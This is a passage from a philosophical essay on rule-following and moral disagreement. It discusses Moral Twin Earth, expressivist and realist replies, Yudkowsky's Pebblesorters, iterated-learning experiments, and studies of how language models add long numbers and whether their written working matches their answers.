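A Martian who had nothing like our feelings could instead record when humans flinch, cry or apologise, study their brains, and develop a theory that predicted very accurately when they would say "cruel". This would show that prediction doesn't require sympathy. But it wouldn't give the non-cognitivist what he needs, because her theory would work by predicting our reactions, not by finding a separate feature of the acts. It would also predict only what people say. If a whole town laughed at a boy who stammers and nobody thought of it as cruel, a good theory would predict that too, but the Martian would need some way to judge the laughter before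 she could conclude that the town was wrong.

If the laughter didn't move the Martian, that wouldn't show that the laughter was harmless, because the Martian could be blind to its cruelty. In a reply to a critic, McDowell says that someone can believe in objective values without holding the "crazy idea" that those values would affect the desires of a person who is blind to them.

The Martian could correct our arithmetic much more easily than our moral judgments. If she could count, and someone had explained pi to her, she could have told William Shanks where his calculation went wrong. She would need to agree with him about what comes after 1000, so McDowell is right that she would depend on a shared reaction. But that reaction could be useful to any creature that keeps track of how many things it has. To tell the town that it was being cruel to the boy, she would need some idea of what it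 is like to be laughed at.

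## Whether minds with different moral practices can disagree

When the visitor answered 5 whenever one of the numbers was 57 or more, the natural conclusion was that she meant quus, so she and Jones had nothing to argue about. We don't usually treat moral words this way. Suppose she called it good to humiliate children, praised people who did it and taught her own family to do it. Most of us would say that she disagrees with Jones, not that she means something else by "good". Philosophers have drawn large conclusions from this contrast since the 1950s, though some doubt that our reaction shows anything about what "good" means.

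### The missionary and the cannibals

R. M. Hare gave the best-known early example in 1952. In Björnsson and McPherson's description of it in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, missionaries come upon a society of cannibals who use a word "good" to commend things, as we do, but apply it to acts of violence and cruelty. Hare thinks the missionaries should still translate it as our "good" and conclude that they and the cannibals disagree about which acts are good.

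The missionaries could instead translate the word as "fierce". Suppose a cannibal spares a prisoner. A missionary says this was good, and another cannibal says it wasn't. If his word means "fierce", he has said only that sparing the prisoner wasn't fierce, and the missionary can agree. But she is trying to get the cannibals to stop killing prisoners, and he is telling her they should carry on. This translation would treat their disagreement as a confusion about vocabulary.

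Tersman (2009), in *Attributing Moral Judgments*, turns Hare's point into a question about when it is appropriate to translate a stranger's words by our moral words. Davidson's principle of charity seems to give the wrong answer, because far more of what the cannibals say is true if we translate their word as "fierce" than if we translate it by a moral word. Grandy's principle of humanity does better. We can imagine growing up among warriors and coming to admire cruelty, so we can understand how the cannibals came to hold a moral view that we reject.

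### Moral Twin Earth

In a series of papers that began in 1991, the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a subtler example to challenge a theory that Richard Boyd and others had defended. On this theory, a moral word stands for whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of it. Moral words are thus like "water", which stood for H2O even before people knew any chemistry, because H2O was what led them to use the word. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains that if the property of maximizing happiness regulates our praise, then "right" stands for that property, even if we have never thought of it that way.

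Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water", but Putnam argued that their word means something different from ours, so an Earthling who says that XYZ isn't water doesn't contradict them.

On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, much as we do, but a different natural property regulates their use of these words. Suppose that on Earth the property is maximizing happiness, and that on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to a set of duties, one of which forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefits. The two peoples agree about most acts, since killing innocent people rarely makes the world happier. But in one case, killing an innocent person would save five others. The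 Earthlings say that killing him is right, and the Twin Earthlings say that it isn't.

On Boyd's theory, both sides are correct, as in the case of the visitor who means quus. The killing maximizes happiness, which is what "right" stands for on Earth, but it breaks a duty, so it isn't what "right" stands for on Moral Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons think it is far more natural to say that the two peoples mean the same thing and hold different moral beliefs. If "right" worked as "water" does, they argue, it should seem natural to say that the two peoples mean different things. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think this objection is fatal to any version of naturalist moral realism it applies to.

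### What holds the subject fixed

If this intuition is sound, something other than the acts they apply to must give the two peoples' words the same meaning. In the cases from Hare, Horgan and Timmons, both peoples use the words to decide how to act and to criticise one another. Björnsson and McPherson describe the reverse case, a community that applies a word to much the same acts that we call wrong, but whose members make the classification out of curiosity and have never cared about it. It is much less clear that they think those acts are wrong. So the meaning of a moral word seems to depend more on its use in guiding conduct than on which acts it applies to.

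This is also true of "+" to some extent. The visitor who insisted that 120 bolts had appeared from nowhere seemed to mean plus because she used her sum, as Jones does, to work out how many bolts there should be. But people can't use "+" this way for long while giving answers very different from ours, because their answers will keep failing to match recounts. The cannibals face no such check. Their neighbors may fight back, but the cannibals can go on commending cruelty for centuries.

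So people whose moral practices differ can still be talking about the same thing, even when a similar difference in arithmetic would change the subject. As a result, people have more moral disputes than disputes about sums, and fewer of them are merely verbal. Agreement about sums also looks a little more impressive than it is, because we stop counting people as adding if their answers are too different from ours. They then no longer count as disagreeing with us about sums, whereas the cannibals still count as disagreeing with us about what is good. Excluding people in this way can't explain much of the difference between arithmetic and morals, because we hardly ever meet a real person whom we have to exclude. It would matter more if we often met minds very unlike our own.

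### Disagreement in attitude

Expressivists, who develop the non-cognitivist idea that McDowell attacked, have a simple explanation of Moral Twin Earth. Björnsson and McPherson illustrate it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of two lists. A shopper tries to make his cart match his list, while a detective following him tries to make her list match his cart. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and on this view moral judgments are mainly like the shopper's.

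Suppose two shoppers share a cart, and one has veal on his list while the other has written "no meat". They can agree about what is already in the cart and still disagree about what to put in it next. Similarly, the Earthlings and the Twin Earthlings can agree about how much happiness the killing would produce and which duties it would break, and still disagree about whether to do it.

Expressivists have to say which attitude makes a disagreement a *moral* one. A sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly has a negative attitude toward it, but she needn't disagree with someone who thinks the team has done nothing morally wrong. Allan Gibbard's answer, very roughly, is that thinking an act wrong is planning to resent the person who did it, and planning to feel guilty if one were that person.

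David Merli answered with another twin earth, whose people are much like us and apply "wrong" to a very similar range of acts, but feel contempt and shame where we feel resentment and guilt. We would still translate their word as "wrong". Gibbard could say that any plan to punish is enough, but then we can imagine people who plan only to prevent such acts, never to punish them. Expressivists who use the Moral Twin Earth argument against Boyd therefore face a version of it themselves. Whichever attitude they tie to "wrong", someone can describe people who lack it but still seem to disagree with us about what is wrong.

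Björnsson and McPherson respond by giving up the assumption that both sides of a moral disagreement must have the same type of attitude. They suggest that thinking an act wrong is typically a complex state whose parts work together, and they use the function of this state to explain our intuitions about the different cases. They also point out that most other theories, not just expressivism, need to distinguish real moral disagreements from apparent ones. This seems the best reply available. But people's judgments can perform this function more or less fully, and if the judgments of some very different creature performed only half of it, there might be no definite answer to whether it disagreed with us.

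### Whether one property attracts both words

Realists, who think that moral words stand for properties, can also try to keep the intuition. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, proposed that moral properties are especially natural, much as Lewis thought addition more natural than quaddition. If one property is far more natural than its rivals, both peoples' words may stand for it, even if neither people's use fits it exactly. The Earthlings and the Twin Earthlings would then be talking about the same property, and one side would be wrong about the killing.

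This makes their disagreement an ordinary one, but only if the right property is natural enough. Suppose fierceness is about as natural as goodness. The cannibals' use of their word fits fierceness almost perfectly, so the word would probably stand for fierceness, and the missionary would again be talking past them. But when we thought she and the cannibals disagreed, we hadn't asked how natural any of these properties were.

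Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, repeats an example from Matti Eklund that suggests naturalness is the wrong kind of thing to settle such a dispute. Two communities apply the word "tasty" to different foods, and one community's word turns out to pick out a more natural property, perhaps because all the foods its members like contain the same chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Van Roojen could fairly reply that he wants only to explain how the two peoples can be talking about the same thing. But a Twin Earthling who learned that the Earthlings' property was the more natural one might still see no reason to kill the one person.

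Other realists accept that the two peoples don't disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics of Horgan and Timmons who recommend accepting this despite our intuitions. According to Clarke-Doane, Williamson thinks that a lack of disagreement wouldn't threaten realism, since each people could still be stating truths that don't depend on anybody's beliefs. He adds that they could argue about whose property is more natural. This position is consistent, but it makes their argument about whether to kill a person look too much like an argument about which floor is the first floor.

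### Whether the intuition is evidence

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) grants that most people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence about what "right" means. One problem is that Horgan and Timmons say the Twin Earthlings use "the terms 'good' and 'bad'", and if those are our words, they have our meanings by stipulation. Hare's story has a similar flaw. Dowell therefore gives the Twin Earthlings a word "R", which works in their lives much as "right" works in ours, and asks whether we can tell that the two words mean the same.

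In Putnam's example, we apply a word we already know when we decide whether XYZ is water. For Moral Twin Earth, we have to decide whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of ours, and knowing how to use "right" doesn't prepare us to do that. The average child learns about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many of them after meeting them once, and learns moral words early. If knowing the word "right" included the ability to judge Moral Twin Earth, Dowell says, small children would need the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. She compares our intuitions with a non-biologist's guess about whether two processes in a cell are of the same type. The answer depends on which way of classifying them explains the most, so a guess isn't evidence.

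In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defended their intuitions against an earlier attempt by Jorn Sonderholm to debunk them. Dowell's objection seems stronger, and it also counts against expressivists who cite the intuition in support of their own theory. It applies to quus too, because our intuition that the visitor means something else by "+" is also a judgment about an imaginary language. But the judgment about "+" doesn't rest on intuition alone, because Davidson gave a general argument about what an interpreter could find out.

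A similar argument might apply to "R". Dowell thinks that theories of meaning should explain how people communicate and coordinate. An interpreter who translated "R" as "conforms to those duties" would know which acts the Twin Earthlings apply it to, but not that they will condemn her for doing something else. If she translated it as "right", she would know that straight away. So even if our intuitions aren't evidence, there may be a reason of the kind Dowell accepts for translating "R" as "right".

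### Rival concepts of "ought"

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund raises a problem that remains even if we never settle what the Twin Earthlings mean. He asks whether there could be two concepts that both guide decisions the way "ought" does but apply to different acts. If so, two peoples could act differently and each do what it ought to do by its own concept. This would trouble a realist who believes that reality itself favors some ways of acting, because she would have to say what makes our concept the one to follow. She can't just say that we ought to follow it, because the other people can say the same about their concept, using their own "ought."

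Eklund is attracted to the view that there can't be such rivals, because a concept's role in decisions fixes which acts it applies to. On this view, the missionary and the cannibals share a concept, however differently they apply it, and at least one side is wrong, as Hare's example seemed to require. But so many people have used "ought" to reach such different decisions that it is hard to see how its role in decisions could pick out one set of acts.

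Clarke-Doane argues that the conflict over what to do would remain whatever people's words meant. Suppose a traveller to Moral Twin Earth knows everything about both moralities. She knows that she ought to kill one person to save five, and that she "ought-twin" not to. She still has to decide which of these facts to act on. Learning exactly which property each word stands for wouldn't help her decide. Nor would it help to say that she ought to act on what she ought to do, since she also ought-twin to act on what she ought-twin to do.

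Geometry is different. In Euclid's geometry, only one line through a point off a given line is parallel to that line, while in hyperbolic geometry there are infinitely many. Each is true of its own kind of space, and a pure mathematician who understands both has nothing left to decide. A physicist may want to know which describes the space we live in, but she can find out by measuring. Similarly, Jones can accept the truths about both plus and quus, and if he wants to know how many bolts he has, he knows which function to use. The traveller can't accept both moralities in this way, because she can't both kill the man and spare him.

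One could reply that knowing what one ought to do just is having settled what to do, so there is no gap between them. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If having settled what to do is another fact about the agent, then there is also a fact about what she has "settled-twin", and the question of what to do comes back. If it is a decision or a commitment, then something other than knowledge closed the question, which is what non-cognitivists say. He concludes that non-cognitivists avoid the problem if they treat "what ought I to do?" as the question of what to do.

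Adding "twin" to a word and asking which of the two to go by does seem to show something about decisions, whether or not it shows anything about moral facts. The argument may seem too easy, since somebody could also ask whether to believe what is true or what is true-twin, and few people would take that as a problem for geography. Clarke-Doane has a good answer, which is that a person can keep track of both truths and truths-twin, but she has to act in one way and not another. Jones and the visitor can stop arguing about sums if he learns that she means quus, but if he learns that she means something else by "right", they still have to decide together whether to kill the man.

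### The pebble sorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, thinks that creatures with a different morality need not disagree with us. His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares most about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct. They agree about small heaps, such as 23 or 29, but a leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and the opinion took centuries to die out. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

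The reader can work out that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's heaps showed that 1957 is 19 × 103. So the Pebblesorters can make mistakes about heaps, argue about them and learn. But they don't disagree with us, because we also think 91 isn't prime. We don't care whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime.

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky gives a similar account of our own moral words. "Sexy" can mean attractive to whichever person we are discussing, or attractive by one particular taste, whoever is looking. He thinks "right" works in the second way and names one particular computation. That computation covers whether a child lives, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that nobody could write down in full. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds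 if we heard them. If somebody took a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, because "right" doesn't mean "whatever the speaker wants".

On this account, "right" names a function, as "+" does, and a creature that decides by some other function is doing something else. Yudkowsky holds that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be wrong about it. He says that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible and another built to make pencils would act differently without disagreeing. The Pebblesorters in his story overlook this. They are about to build intelligent machines, and they are sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect.

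The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky can't explain ordinary moral disagreement. If Bob's "wrong" refers to Bob's morality and Sally's to hers, they can't be contradicting each other about abortion. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are similar enough that Bob and Sally are probably talking about much the same computation, and that either of them can be wrong about its output, since neither can inspect it directly. He would probably say the same about Hare's cannibals, who are human, so the arguments that persuade the missionary might one day persuade them. He and Hare may therefore agree that the missionary and the cannibals have a real dispute. They would disagree about the Pebblesorters, whose word "correct" guides everything they do. By Hare's test, we should apparently translate it as "good" or "right" and say that the Pebblesorters are mistaken about what matters.

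The rule-following problem makes it hard to say which computation "right" names, because all the moral judgments Jones has made fit infinitely many functions. Yudkowsky appeals to the arguments that would sway Jones, much as Blackburn appeals to the answers a person would keep after investigating, and both face the same difficulty. A demagogue's speech might sway Jones too, and Yudkowsky has to explain why the speech shouldn't count without saying that it would lead Jones away from what is right. Jones and Smith might also have functions that match on the hundred acts they agreed about but differ on the father who let his son lose his summer wages. Their argument about him would then be a misunderstanding that neither could detect. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen, but recommends treating disputes between human beings as real unless there is proof that they aren't.

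Suppose that human settlers land on the Pebblesorters' planet and want the pebbles from a beach to make concrete for a hospital. Hare would call the resulting conflict a disagreement, and Yudkowsky wouldn't. This is partly a difference over the word "disagree", since both can see that the beach can't supply both the hospital and the Pebblesorters' heaps. But Yudkowsky also has a reason to expect that argument won't end the conflict. The philosopher could end a war with two heaps because both countries were already asking which heaps were correct, and the settlers aren't asking that.

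## What tests show about how people and machines extend a rule

Whether Jones and the visitor misunderstand each other or really disagree depends on how each would handle cases that neither has met. The creatures discussed so far have been imaginary, but psychologists have watched real people extend patterns from a few examples, and computer scientists have given long sums to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. How much such a test can show depends partly on what the tester believed beforehand.

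### What 3,249 right answers prove

Suppose a tester gives a machine all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers below 57, and it gets every one right. Before the test, she thought it was a thousand times as likely to compute plus as quus. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she multiplies her odds after each answer by the probability of that answer if the machine computes plus, divided by its probability if the machine computes quus. Plus and quus both give 80 for 40 + 40, so she multiplies by 1. The same is true of the other 3,248 answers, so her odds are still 1,000 to 1, and a colleague who began with even odds still has even odds.

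Allowing for slips makes no difference. If the machine gives the right answer for its function 99 percent of the time, she divides 0.99 by 0.99 and still gets 1.

Suppose a tester asks a machine for 68 + 57 and it answers 125. Unless the machine made a mistake, it isn't computing Kripke's quus, which gives 5, or any similar function that departs from plus at 68 or earlier. But a function that departs from plus at 69 also gives 125, so the answer doesn't change the odds between that function and plus.

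Suppose the tester considers ten rivals to plus, which depart from it at 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000. She gives plus a probability of 90 percent and each rival 1 percent. When the machine gets 550 + 1 right, she rules out the five rivals that depart from plus at 500 or earlier. Plus now has a probability of about 95 percent, but it is still 90 times as likely as each remaining rival. Her colleague, who gave all eleven hypotheses the same probability, rules out the same five and is left with six, so he thinks there is about a 17 percent chance that the machine computes plus. If the machine also gets 1,000 + 1 right, both of them will be certain of plus, but only because neither considered a rival that departs from it later.

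So what favors plus over the rivals that survive is the tester's leaning before she saw any evidence, which statisticians call her prior. The learner has a leaning too. A child who has seen only small sums could continue them in endlessly many ways, and she picks plus without ever considering quus. The tester's confidence in plus is reasonable if the learner in front of her leans the same way as she does. (The tester's problem is one of underdetermination, which is milder than the skeptic's.)

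### Chains of learners

Some evidence suggests that people lean the same way. In an experiment published in 2007, psychologists tested 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette individually on computers. The screen showed a blue bar, and the student used a slider to set a red bar to the height she thought should go with it. A yellow bar then showed the correct height. After 50 rounds with blue bars of different widths, she set the heights for 50 more without feedback. She had already seen half of these widths, and the other half were new.

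Her answers in this last part became the "correct" heights for the next student, whose answers went to the student after that, until nine students had taken part. None of them knew that their answers would train somebody else. The psychologists ran 32 of these chains, eight for each of four starting patterns. In one pattern the height rose steadily with the width, and in another it fell steadily. A third was U-shaped, and the fourth paired heights with widths at random.

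Within a few students, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a straight line in which wider blue bars went with taller red ones. Eight had started with that line, so the evidence comes from the other 24. Of those, 20 settled on it, three settled on a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the ninth student.

A mathematical result led the psychologists to expect the chains to end at the learners' shared leaning. It assumes that all the learners have the same prior, revise it by Bayes's rule, and then pick a hypothesis at random, with likelier hypotheses picked more often. If the current learners' hypotheses across many chains are distributed according to the prior, the data they produce are, on average, what the prior predicts. When the next learners revise the prior on those data and pick hypotheses, their hypotheses have the same distribution. So once the chains reach the prior, they stay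 there. Under fairly general conditions, chains that start anywhere else drift toward it, and what the first learner saw eventually stops mattering.

The experiment supports what McDowell and Ginsborg assume, that people with a similar background find the same continuation natural. The evidence is limited because all the students attended one university, and judging the height of a bar isn't much like doing a sum. The experiment also doesn't show where the tendency comes from. The students might have been born with it or learned it from a lifetime of seeing bigger things go with bigger things.

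A shared leaning doesn't make anyone right, either. The students who started with the U-shaped pattern had a good rule to learn, but it disappeared along their chains. Similarly, people's leanings may explain why Jones and Smith both came to mean plus by "+", but not why 68 plus 57 is 125.

### The same method on a language model

Researchers have since used such chains to look for language models' leanings. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as the learner. In each round, GPT-4 makes a prediction from data that its previous answer helped produce. Nobody retrains it between rounds, so it can learn only from the prompt. The researchers ran 100 chains and expected them to end at the model's prior.

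That holds only if the model uses the examples in its prompt roughly as Bayes's rule requires and picks its answers at random in proportion to their probability. A model that always gives its most probable answer breaks the second condition, so its chains may not end at its prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this problem using a task in which models estimate proportions, and reports that researchers have also applied the method to the strength of causes and to everyday quantities.

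None of these tasks requires a model to continue a function, so they don't show whether a model exposed to small sums tends to continue them with plus. To find that out, the tester has to look at how models add.

### Adding from left to right

People add from right to left, so that they know what to carry. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so a digit can depend on a carry from columns it hasn't worked out yet. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models estimate the carry by looking just one column ahead.

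A shortcut that adds only the hundreds and tens digits gives the correct first digit of 147 + 291. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13, so the answer begins with 4. But for 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether that column carries depends on the units, which the shortcut ignores. The sum is 402, and someone who used the shortcut and guessed that nothing carried would start with 3.

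Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so the shortcut usually works for adding two numbers. With four numbers, the units column can carry up to 3, so the shortcut can fail whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens about three times in ten. The paper does find that models become less accurate as they add more numbers.

This is a real deviant rule, but it is much easier to detect than quus because it goes wrong on ordinary three-digit sums. A tester who picks sums at random will soon find one where its answer differs from that of plus.

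Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 sums of two numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 percent of GPT-5's and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model adds as if one of the numbers were shifted a few places to the left or right. In the other, it carries when a column comes to 9 or fails to carry when a column comes to 10. The second kind can occur in the tens column of 147 + 255, which comes to 10 including the 1 carried from the units.

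Some of the errors are not ones a schoolteacher would expect. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues attribute this to how the model's input is split, with long numbers divided into blocks of three digits and any leftover digits put in a shorter block at the end.

The carrying errors look much more like human slips. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple model in which each borderline carry has the same small chance p of going wrong, whatever happened before. A sum with n borderline carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum has about 15 of them, so it comes out right 86 percent of the time if p is 1 percent, but only 46 percent of the time if p is 5 percent. The simple model matched the errors of several language models fairly well, and those of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, especially closely.

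Brown, who never carries, gets the wrong answer whenever a sum needs a carry. A machine that computed quus would add correctly up to a certain point and then always answer 5. A machine that makes occasional slips gets gradually less accurate as sums get longer, even if its accuracy on each column stays the same. So a gradual decline in accuracy isn't a sign that a machine has switched to a different function.

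### Handing over the rule

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They compare a model's training data to Jones's past sums and conclude that good scores on more sums of the same sort can't show that a model has acquired the rule for addition. One of their tests therefore gives models the rule and checks whether they can keep applying it.

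The rule is school addition written as a repeating procedure. It keeps track of the remaining digits of both numbers, the carry, and the answer so far. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1, which leaves 9 and 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carried 1, writes 1 in front of the 2, and carries 1 again. No digits remain, so it puts the last carry at the front and returns 112. The researchers asked models to write out every stage and then the answer, for 100 sums at each length.

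Barman and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and apparently gave five of them an addition test. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, got 90 percent of five-digit sums right but only 39 percent of 35-digit sums. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 percent to zero.

At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers came with a correct record of the stages. That count may be too high, because the paper's appendix reports that even a looser scoring method found no correct records. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model gave the correct total, 96,460, but its written stages had a 0 for every digit of the answer, and following them to the end would have given 100,000. Across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result of its written working.

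When a child shows her work, a teacher can usually see how she got her answer, and can pass her even if she made a slip on the way. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a 2025 blog post, doubts that this method works for language models, because the steps a model writes are just more output and may not reflect how it reached its answer. Barman and colleagues' results support this doubt for Qwen3-32B, which did not get 96,460 by the procedure it wrote down. Giving the model the rule also helped less than one might expect, which fits Wittgenstein's point that a written rule still has to be applied.

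Barman and colleagues conclude that the models haven't fully mastered such rules. The faulty working is stronger evidence for this than the decline in accuracy, because accuracy would fall on longer sums even if the chance of a slip in each column stayed the same. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns as a five-digit one, so a model that gets 90 percent right at five digits would get 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, right at 35.

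| Model | Correct at 5 digits | Expected at 35 digits, if slips per column stay the same | Correct at 35 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 48% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 82% | 25% | 0% |

With only 100 sums at each length, chance could easily account for the gap between 48 and 39. So Qwen3-32B may have been about as accurate per column on the long sums as on the short ones, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct clearly was not.

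Barman and colleagues also separated knowing a formula from applying it. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so her income is (a − b − c) × d. The researchers asked models for the formula, then had them apply it to a new problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 corresponding new problems when the quantities were ordinary, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. A model can therefore state the right formula and still often miscalculate the result. Qwen3-32B did about as badly with the same quantities when it wasn't asked to use its formula, so the difficulty seems to have been the calculation.

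### Changing a model's leaning

The tester's odds suggested that two learners given the same examples could extend them differently if they had different leanings. For example, Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76 percent of new sums of that size right, but none with numbers of 21 to 24 digits.

They then trained the model on sums of the same size, but added position markers that showed which column each digit belonged to. Its accuracy rose to 92 percent within the range it had trained on, 73 percent at 21 or 22 digits, and 34 percent at 23 or 24. The markers contain no information about carrying. Barman and colleagues say the markers act as a bias about how to extend the examples, which the tester would call a leaning.

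This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model's leaning, as well as its examples, determines how it extends a rule. It also shows that people can deliberately change that leaning. But the improved model still failed on most sums that were only three or four digits longer than its training sums, so it leaned toward plus less firmly than a child does. Barman and colleagues note that other researchers have documented similar failures on longer numbers, including Yang Yan and colleagues in a test of two-integer addition published in 2025.

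### What the wrong answers leave open

Neither Bie and colleagues nor Barman and colleagues tested people on their sums. The blog post suggests that people would probably also make mistakes in very long multiplications, or lose patience. It cites an experiment by Yuntian Deng in which OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69 percent right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass her exam without being tested on the longer ones. When William Shanks made an error at the 528th decimal place of pi, nobody concluded that he had been following a different rule. We should be equally slow to conclude this about a machine that gets a 35-digit sum wrong.

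People also use calculators for long sums, and models can use programs in a similar way. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the addition. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. Barman and colleagues gave their models no such tools and switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which it works at length before answering. They accept that tools might extend the range over which models add correctly. A model that uses a program for its sums will usually be right, but, as with the two identical calculators, the standard for the program's answers comes from the people who wrote it.

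All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are already a poor guide to the best systems. Bie and colleagues point out that by early 2026 models had won medals in international mathematics competitions and helped to prove new results. In people, skill at advanced mathematics is excellent evidence of being able to add. Bie and colleagues' results suggest that it is much weaker evidence in a model, and that a tester who assumes otherwise is relying on a habit formed by dealing with people.

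### Trusting a model that has always been right

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even if a future model passed every test mathematicians could think of, we still wouldn't have properly mathematical reasons to believe the results of its apparent proofs. The model would have learned from a finite number of examples, so it might have learned a pattern that differs from ours in some case we haven't checked. For example, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5.

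Tanswell and Berg argue only that the model's past answers don't guarantee its future ones. They don't claim that the model would be *following* a deviant rule. A random number generator might happen to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 without following "add 2" or any other rule. We could be almost certain that the model was right, but only in the way that mathematicians can be almost certain that a huge number is prime after running the Miller-Rabin test. The test can make this as probable as they like without ever proving it.

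An obvious objection is that all of this is equally true of human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg reply that mathematicians have very similar biology and culture, and that we know from long experience that they seldom diverge and are easily corrected when they do. They think models are more like an alien intelligence, and that we already know models respond in strange and arbitrary ways. They therefore call their argument targeted, because it gives a reason to doubt models in particular without undermining our trust in one another.

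The chains of students support their claim that people lean the same way. But their reply doesn't fit well with the case they started from. They asked us to imagine a model that had passed every test, and its answers would no longer look strange or arbitrary. Long experience of mathematicians is also a record of past reliability, which is what they say can't assure us about a model. Once a model has a similar record, the main difference left is its nature and upbringing. That is a reason to start with lower odds that it computes plus, but it doesn't rule out that a long enough record could make us as confident in the model as we are in a colleague.

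Mathematicians could also check the model's proofs themselves, but Tanswell and Berg think this is harder than it sounds. Referees know what kinds of mistakes people make and where to look for them, whereas a model's mistakes could be anywhere, in prose that reads like an expert's. Readers also find it harder to stay alert for errors as the model makes fewer of them.

Programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Talia Ringer has argued that a model's unreliability doesn't matter if it writes a formal proof of a theorem we have already stated, because the checker will reject a bad one. Tanswell and Berg answer that a model can also make mistakes when it translates an ordinary proof into the formal language. The checker may then reject the translation of a sound proof, or accept a proof of something trivial or of something other than the theorem.

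This is a good reason not to rely on a model's translations, but it doesn't affect the case Ringer describes. If a mathematician writes the formal statement herself, she needs to state the theorem correctly and have a working checker, but she doesn't need to know what the model would do in other cases.

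## Whether moral agreement between people and AI systems is more fragile

The Pebblesorters were sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. Some moral realists have a similar hope for human morality. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, thought that some moral claims are true in much the way mathematical claims are, and that people could come to agree on them through careful thought. One might then expect a very able machine to find these truths too. It would get the 528th decimal place of pi right even if nobody had told it about William Shanks's mistake, since that digit doesn't depend on anyone's upbringing. By the same argument, it would eventually see that humiliating children is wrong, whatever its makers had taught it.

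An opponent who has learned from Wittgenstein can object to this convergence argument with three premises:

1. People agree about sums because they share a practice of teaching, using and correcting number words.
2. People and AI systems share less moral practice than arithmetical practice.
3. Agreement that rests on less shared practice is more fragile.

If all three are true, moral agreement between people and AI systems is more fragile than their agreement on sums. We could then infer little from a machine's success with pi about whether it will come to share our morals.

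Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (2022), come close to making this objection. They hold that following a rule depends on ongoing engagement with a community that can correct you. Basketball players can show a newcomer where to stand for a free throw, and people who count can tell a child that 1002 comes after 1000. But people disagree about abortion and capital punishment, so there may be no widely agreed community to judge whether someone is following an ethical rule.

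The objection is compatible with the existence of moral truths. Kripke's skeptic likewise agreed that 68 plus 57 is 125 and questioned only what Jones meant. But a moral realist has to explain why a machine with different training would be thinking about those truths, when the Pebblesorters think about something else.

### Two ways for agreement to be fragile

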